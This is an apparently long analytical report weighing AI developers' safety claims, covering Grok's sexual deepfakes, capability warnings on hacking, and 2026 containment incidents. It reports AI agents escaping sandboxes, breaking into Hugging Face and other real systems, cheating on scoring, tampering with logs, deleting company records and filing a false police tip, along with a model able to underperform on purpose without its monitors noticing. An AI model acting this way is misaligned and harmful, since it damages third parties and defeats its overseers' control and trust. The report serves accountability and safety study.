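Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and X to court in February. The companies' lawyers gave the most sweeping assurance on 6 March, when they wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted such images. On 9 March Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a video of him stripping, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). At the hearing on 12 March, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch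 court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). That claim was much more defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' letter of six days earlier.

The lawyers had also denied that Grok could produce sexual images of children. In court the companies admitted that they had never tested prompts that specified a child's age, because doing so would be illegal. That is a real obstacle to testing and a good reason not to make a categorical denial. The Amsterdam court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, with fines of €100,000 a day for each company that disobeyed.

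Regulators have been slower than journalists to reach conclusions. In June 2026 the Canadian commissioner found that xAI and X had added several layers of safeguards but had not demonstrated that they worked. The commissioner ran no tests and relied on the companies' submissions and public reports. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material on Grok's platform that same month, although old images can stay online after a company stops new ones. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build in permanent safeguards, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Nine months later it was still gathering evidence and had not reached provisional findings,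 according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

### Safeguards that held

The Reuters reporters also tried identical or nearly identical requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time. Meta had told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for intimate images of people who had not consented, and OpenAI had said it had safeguards in place. The results matched both assurances for requests of this kind. Google's parent company did not comment, so it gave no assurance to compare with Gemini's refusals.

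The reporters did not try to trick the rival chatbots, and a determined user might have got further. No developer can stop all abuse, but the comparison still weakens xAI's defence because three rivals had blocked plain requests that Grok usually fulfilled.

### What testing before release can miss

Suppose that a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, and that its users have a billion conversations a week. It will then fail about 1,000 times a week. Before release, the developer tests it on 10,000 typical conversations. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

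1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The developer therefore has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and could honestly report that it found none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need to test about 3 million conversations. Someone would also have to notice the failure. An automated checker that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about 3,000 false alarms along with about three real cases.

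Averages can hide rare harm even when it occurs during a trial. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, a week-long trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. If ChatGPT answered all 15 badly and they all disliked the answers, the approval rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. Some might even like the answers, since a person whose delusion the model has encouraged may well be pleased.

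Short tests miss risk that builds up over a long conversation. If each answer had a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, a one-answer test would almost always find nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 answers would be 63%. The risk may be higher still, because OpenAI found that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by deliberately testing difficult cases, as OpenAI did in October 2025, but they have to think of the danger first. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and xAI did not foresee mass misuse. Developers also have to test the whole product. Tests of the model alone could have missed both Grok's antisemitic posts, which xAI attributed to code around the model, and the surge in images, which followed the addition of a button.

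These limits excuse some failures much better than others. ChatGPT's lapses in long conversations fit the pattern of rare, slowly developing harm. The sycophantic update fits only partly, because OpenAI's testers sensed a problem and managers released the update anyway. The limits hardly excuse Grok's images. If Grok granted 82% of plain requests, a tester who made five would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing all five refused.

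### Why nobody can count the safe releases

Nobody knows how many releases have passed without a notable incident, because nobody keeps a complete list of releases. Public registries are for recording harm, so they would not normally include an update that caused no trouble. For example, the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). It is also unclear what should count as a release. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each often combining many smaller changes, while the trouble with Grok's images began with a new feature.

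A release with no reported problems may still have been unsafe. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, but did not publicly acknowledge until that August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made with its standalone chatbot. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, which would let outsiders count its releases.

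## Claims that a model is, or is not, dangerous

A developer that wrongly calls a model dangerous holds up useful work and teaches people to ignore warnings, while one that wrongly calls a model harmless may release it without adequate safeguards. Since 2019 developers have held back or restricted several models on safety grounds, and outside testers have confirmed much of what they said about the most recent models' hacking ability. Findings that a model is not dangerous rest on weaker evidence, as some developers now admit.

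### From test results to a finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers safety, has thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

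No single test measures how dangerous a model is. Developers usually begin with automated tests, in which the model attacks practice systems and a program records whether it succeeds. Experts then try harder tasks with the model. For biological and chemical weapons, developers also run uplift trials, which compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. At Anthropic, specialists then write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

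The evidence often doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that five of ten novices succeed at a task with the model's help and two of ten succeed without it. Even if the model were useless, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The trial therefore doesn't show that the model helps, much less that it is harmless.

The policy Anthropic followed in 2025 required stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. Many warnings therefore take the form "we cannot rule it out". Such a statement can accurately describe the evidence even if the model later proves harmless, so it is more useful to check whether the model had the capability.

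### GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) defends as a way to gain time to study risks and benefits. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, unless misuse of the second-largest version or a research partner's findings led it to reconsider.

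OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Because OpenAI published the report alongside the full model, the report could only describe what people had done with the smaller versions. It is evidence against the fear that those versions would cause immediate trouble, but provides almost no evidence about the full model, which had worried OpenAI most.

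OpenAI also had a reason to be cautious that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Both could be right, since practicing a cautious release is useful even when the model is not dangerous.

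Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company released the model publicly with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had done clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it had not established that the model needed these protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons.

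Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Eleven months later, it still thought it "hard to be confident" whether Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic therefore probably never had a firm answer for Opus 4.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix flaws. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction. The model's system card concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low", so anyone who read only its threshold findings would have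 missed the most important warning, which was about the model's ability to exploit zero-days.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". In May, AISI tested a later version on two simulated company networks that nobody was defending. That version took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten.

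*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together for Mythos Preview, finding software flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on tests that mostly measure the second skill. The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier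 tools.

Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The release is consistent with the April warning, because Anthropic says it told people then that it hoped to offer such models widely once its safeguards were strong enough. But the safeguards now matter much more, because an attacker who got around them would have the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell.

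### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

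Outside testers also found that Astra was much more capable than Sol, but they did not find every ability in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, wrote that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Later, AISI tested both models on a simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished, while Sol never did. This network had no defenders either, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI had intended.

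OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". But even the examples OpenAI published cover only one browser and one operating system, while its definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also paraphrased the threshold more loosely in September, as attacks on "many well-protected systems". Treating Astra as Critical was a reasonable precaution, but the public evidence falls somewhat short of the definition.

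OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It said that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve, and it is not yet known whether they do.

### Findings that a model is below a threshold

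OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical, for hacking. Irregular's and AISI's later results support that rating. Sol failed at tasks that Astra could do, and it is debatable whether even Astra meets the definition of Critical. The main complication is that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test that summer. How much this counts against OpenAI's ratings depends on which model was responsible and how well defended those systems were.

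Anthropic's finding in February 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards is harder to check. Three months later, the company could not make the same finding about Opus 4. The earlier finding could still have been right, because Opus 4 was a more capable model and Anthropic had warned that models in the near future might need more protection. But by May, the finding about Sonnet 3.7 was no longer a reason to feel reassured about Anthropic's models in general.

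In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below a threshold for automated AI research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model had improved on earlier models by more than the usual trend, but Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up the research.

One reason was that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the objective tests, so they could no longer show the extent of its abilities. Anthropic had to rely more on trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". It also admitted finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

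These admissions are a good reason to trust Anthropic's candour, but they do little to support its conclusion. Outsiders can hardly check that conclusion, because they would need to know how fast Anthropic's internal research was moving and how much of that speed was due to AI.

A model could also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this without being pushed. But if a future model as capable as Astra gets a low score, the developer will need to show that the model did not underperform on purpose.

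| Claim | Developer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 is too open to misuse to publish yet | OpenAI, February 2019 | unresolved |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 does not need ASL-3 | Anthropic, February 2025 | unresolved |
| Claude Opus 4 may need ASL-3 | Anthropic, May 2025 | unresolved |
| Mythos Preview is a "leap" in finding and exploiting flaws | Anthropic, April 2026 | partly borne out |
| Mythos Preview is below the automated research threshold | Anthropic, April 2026 | unresolved |
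| GPT-5.6 Sol is High, not Critical, for hacking | OpenAI, 2026 | borne out |
| Astra is Critical for hacking | OpenAI, September 2026 | partly borne out |

All three claims with a definite result are about hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked and outsiders can repeat the test. Nobody can safely or legally run the equivalent experiment for a biological weapon.

### Are the warnings marketing?

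Sceptics suspect that developers call their models dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. In the case of Mythos Preview, the best evidence for this view is that no cyber catastrophe followed the general release of a comparable model from a competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model was on general release when AISI found it roughly as good at hacking as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, Digital Today reported.

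Part of the explanation is that AISI had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. The stronger version took over the first simulated network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, but with so few attempts the gap could easily be luck. Epoch AI's wider comparison also puts the stronger version ahead, though the two models' confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5.5 therefore gives reason to question Anthropic's decision, but not its claim that Mythos Preview was very good at hacking. OpenAI had also been adding safeguards against hacking to its models since February. GPT-5.5 suggests that Anthropic could have released a model with safeguards sooner, but is much weaker evidence that a model without them would have been harmless.

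If a warning is only an advertisement, it should cost the developer little. The GPT-2 warning fits this description reasonably well, because in 2019 OpenAI had no commercial language model whose sales a delay could hurt. The 2026 warnings were more expensive. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, although nobody outside the company knows what those sales would have been worth. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it was giving away its own service, partly to large companies that might become paying customers.

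OpenAI published more about the effects of its precautions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stronger security after the break-in and the warning about Astra, including a temporary training pause. It estimates that monitoring OpenAI's models in research took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Yet Astra was on sale 27 days after the first warning, so the delay to its release cannot have been long.

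These costs make it unlikely that the 2026 warnings were *only* marketing, but marketing may still have been one motive, because a company benefits when people hear that its model is powerful. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Its reputation may have helped to justify the price, but a more capable model would probably have been expensive anyway. AISI's tests are better evidence than any argument about motives, because Mythos Preview's scores didn't depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain from the announcement.

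### Why a precaution makes its own warning hard to score

Suppose a developer warns that an unrestricted release of its model would have a 50% chance of causing a serious attack within a year. It therefore restricts the model, which cuts the chance to 5%. If the warning is right, there is still a 95% chance of a quiet year. If it is wrong and the model is harmless, a quiet year is certain. Someone who initially gave the warning a 50% chance of being right should, after a quiet year, lower that to

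0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

If the developer had released the model without restrictions, a quiet year would have been much more informative, lowering the figure to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or about 33%. The better a precaution works, the less anyone learns about whether it was needed. A company that restricts a harmless model can also avoid embarrassment, because it can always credit the restrictions for the lack of harm.

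A serious attack would also be ambiguous, because the warning might have been right and the safeguards might have failed, or the attackers might have used something other than the model. Testers can still measure the model's abilities by switching off the safeguards in a closed environment, as AISI did with Astra.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Attacks did rise after the 2026 warnings, though the evidence took a while to appear. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented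 rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching increase in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The increase had apparently begun well before officials were confident enough to announce it. This is a reason to be careful with statements like OpenAI's in 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse *so far*.

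The rise in AI-driven attacks came in the same month as Astra's release, but the NCSC's description of the attacks does not fit the warning about Astra well. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The software worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. Organisations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks by following standard security advice.

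OpenAI and Anthropic had stressed the danger of zero-days in well-defended systems, but the attackers mostly used familiar methods faster and against more targets. The rise therefore supports the general warning that AI would help attackers, but it is weak evidence for the specific warnings about Mythos Preview and Astra. It does not refute those warnings either, because both developers had restricted the abilities in question. Some resellers may have been offering access to leading commercial models, but the NCSC did not name any.

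Open models may provide a better test. AISI's findings suggest that they are four to six months behind the best closed models, and the NCSC expects them to reach hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. If attackers then begin to use zero-days against well-defended organisations, the 2026 warnings will look much better founded. If attackers keep exploiting old flaws and forgotten passwords, the developers will have described their models' abilities correctly but misjudged how criminals would use them.

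## Claims about containment and the seriousness of incidents

Developers run a model without its usual safeguards to measure how well it can hack, so they have to keep it away from real computers. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Each company investigated itself, published what it found and then revised its account to include what its first audit had missed.

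### What the developers had said about isolation

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it manages severe risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists sandboxes (closed test environments) with restricted outbound access among the recommended security measures. That wording guarantees little, but OpenAI (2026) made a stronger claim on 21 July, when it wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". The same post disclosed an escape from that environment.

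Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, which was false in the tests that went wrong. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew this until July, so it was an honest mistake, but nobody had properly checked whether the tests were connected to the internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating a computer) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. While attempting a very hard hacking test, they had searched Hugging Face's database for the answers. OpenAI did not play down the seriousness of the break-in, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

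OpenAI's first account of how far the agents had gone was incomplete. By 24 July other AI executives were asking for more details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the impact was wider than OpenAI had initially reported.

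A more important revision came on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The July post had said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of an alert on 19 July. But in late May, another team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, security staff opened an incident, fixed the faults they knew about and allowed testing to resume. The people in charge did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

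OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking. The July post, which named Sol first, might make the incident seem like stronger evidence against that rating than it is. According to the August account, an internal research model carried out most of the attack, while agents running Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data into a public dataset.

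### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They produced 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

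*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

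In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could deny the researchers future access. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The scope seems a more serious limit. OpenAI defined the incident as the events of 7–13 July, which excluded the May warnings and the week after the incident, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. The researchers also concentrated on the models, so the explanation of why staff missed the warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

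Even so, METR's outside report contains evidence that OpenAI's technical report lacks. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which METR's report does quote. OpenAI's blog post of the same day did include some striking excerpts, including one where an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued it.

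### Anthropic's first scan and its second

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff began on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, and started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that 141,006 test runs were reviewed. In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but it broke into a real organisation's systems instead. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, the security company that later helped to test OpenAI's Astra. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

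In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the first scan had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January 2026, although the July report had dated the earliest to April. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, together with the results of a scan of about 481 million transcripts from training and many kinds of test. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

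Statisticians can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both have missed. Here the first search found three incidents, the second found four, and three appeared in both, so the estimated total is

3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4

That would mean nothing is missing. But the method assumes that the searches are independent, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second. Both searches could also have missed further cases for the same reason. This is a concern because one of Anthropic's experiments found that monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the worst incident, since the monitor accepted the model's repeated assertion that it was in a simulation. The large scan did catch that incident, so it avoided this error at least in that case.

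On 31 August, Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) why it had not noticed the four incidents earlier. A large security programme that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by other companies, and staff had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The incidents involved seven runs, so if staff had reviewed a random 1% of transcripts, they would have had only about a 7% chance of picking any of them.

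### From "operational failure" to misalignment

Anthropic revised its initial judgement of the incidents' severity more than its count of them. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the tests badly and Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The main evidence that Claude believed this was what it had written while working. Six weeks later Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on that basis.

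By then Anthropic's researchers had experimented on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and had used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. The researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly affected its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been properly closed.

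The newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism", while warning that three cases proved little. When researchers reran that model in the experiments, it usually continued the attack. The September report also states that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company. In July, Anthropic had mentioned only that the model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data.

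Some of the new evidence was reassuring. Anthropic had said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these attacks, and its tests of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 supported this for the first three incidents. In a simulated test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic was unsure how well this result would apply to real systems.

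According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain what happened. This makes it harder to blame the earlier incidents mainly on a faulty setup. It also shows that an outside tester can lose control of a model.

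The Next Web repeated Anthropic's first explanation after it had been retracted. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, its article about the September report, said that Claude had been wrongly informed about its environment "and the model believed it".

### "Minimal" impact and a false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on paid data and submitted forms on real websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. It had briefed the White House about the cases that involved government agencies.

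Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

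The police first heard about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The tip was more than seven weeks old when Anthropic announced the results of its largest scan, and the police didn't hear about it for another four weeks. The scan may not have included that transcript, or Anthropic may have missed the tip or thought it too minor to report then.

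"Minimal" fairly describes the harm done. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, but Anthropic had no control over that. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after a nonexistent suspect, and during those 81 days they could not have known that a machine had made the tip up. Anthropic compared the severity of its incidents "from an alignment and security perspective", which gives little weight to what worried the police.

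### OpenAI's second escape

In its August post, OpenAI described new controls designed to stop one compromised piece of software from opening a route to the internet by itself. It also said staff who received one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, another research model found a gap in the restrictions and reached the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July had "proved insufficient".

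However, monitoring had improved. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face for about a week before an alert led to an investigation. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also notes, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If this was one of the most severe alerts, the response was far slower than OpenAI had said it should be.

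OpenAI paused some training and rebuilt its defences. In October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline environments and large-scale attempts by its strongest models to break out of them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. Finding weaknesses this way is much better than learning about them from another company. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would remove most of September's delay if it works in an emergency, but only OpenAI has reported testing it.

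### Candour or blind spots?

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | from 10 July | 20 July, after early signs in May | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | by 7 October | 9 October |
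| OpenAI's second escape | 20 September | within 15 minutes | by 26 September |

Once the companies recognised an incident, they usually told the public within days or weeks. Most of the longest delays came before anyone had noticed the incident, so a promise to disclose quickly would have done little to help the affected organisations.

The best evidence of candour is that Anthropic reported break-ins the victims had not detected, and later withdrew an explanation that had made Claude look better. It could probably have kept quiet about both. OpenAI had less choice about its first disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating. OpenAI's admission in August that staff had seen warning signs in May was more voluntary, although METR's researchers had been working in its offices by then.

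But Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the fourth incident because METR was about to see the transcripts, so the prospect of outside review helped before the reviewers had published anything. Both companies therefore seem to have been fairly open about the incidents they found but poor at detecting them. A regulator can believe a developer's account of a known incident without assuming there were no others.

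The direction of the revisions is also informative, more so for severity than for counts. The number of incidents found normally rises as a search widens, so Anthropic's increase from three to four was not very surprising. A severity judgement could move either way, and Anthropic came to see the same events as more serious, mainly because its first explanation had relied on the model's account of itself.

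| Claim | Developer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment" | OpenAI, 21 July | contradicted |
| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | OpenAI, 21 July | partly borne out |
| The review found three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, 30 July | partly borne out |
| The incidents were mainly operational failures | Anthropic, 30 July | partly borne out |
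| Safeguards on released models would have blocked the attacks | Anthropic, 30 July | borne out, in Anthropic's own tests |
| A scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious | Anthropic, 9 September | unresolved |
| The October cases had "minimal real-world impact" | Anthropic, 9 October | borne out for the police tip, otherwise unresolved |

METR's agreement with Anthropic could provide a stronger check than its six days at OpenAI. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. METR has also asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports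 that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have long lists of incidents partly because they searched for them and published the results.

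## Promises about future conduct

A developer can only guess what AI models will do in two years, but it largely controls whether it publishes a report on time or stops training a model it considers dangerous. A broken promise is therefore better evidence of a developer's reliability than a failed forecast, although circumstances can change enough to excuse breaking a promise. Outsiders may learn very little from a kept promise if the developer would have done the same thing anyway.

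### The White House commitments

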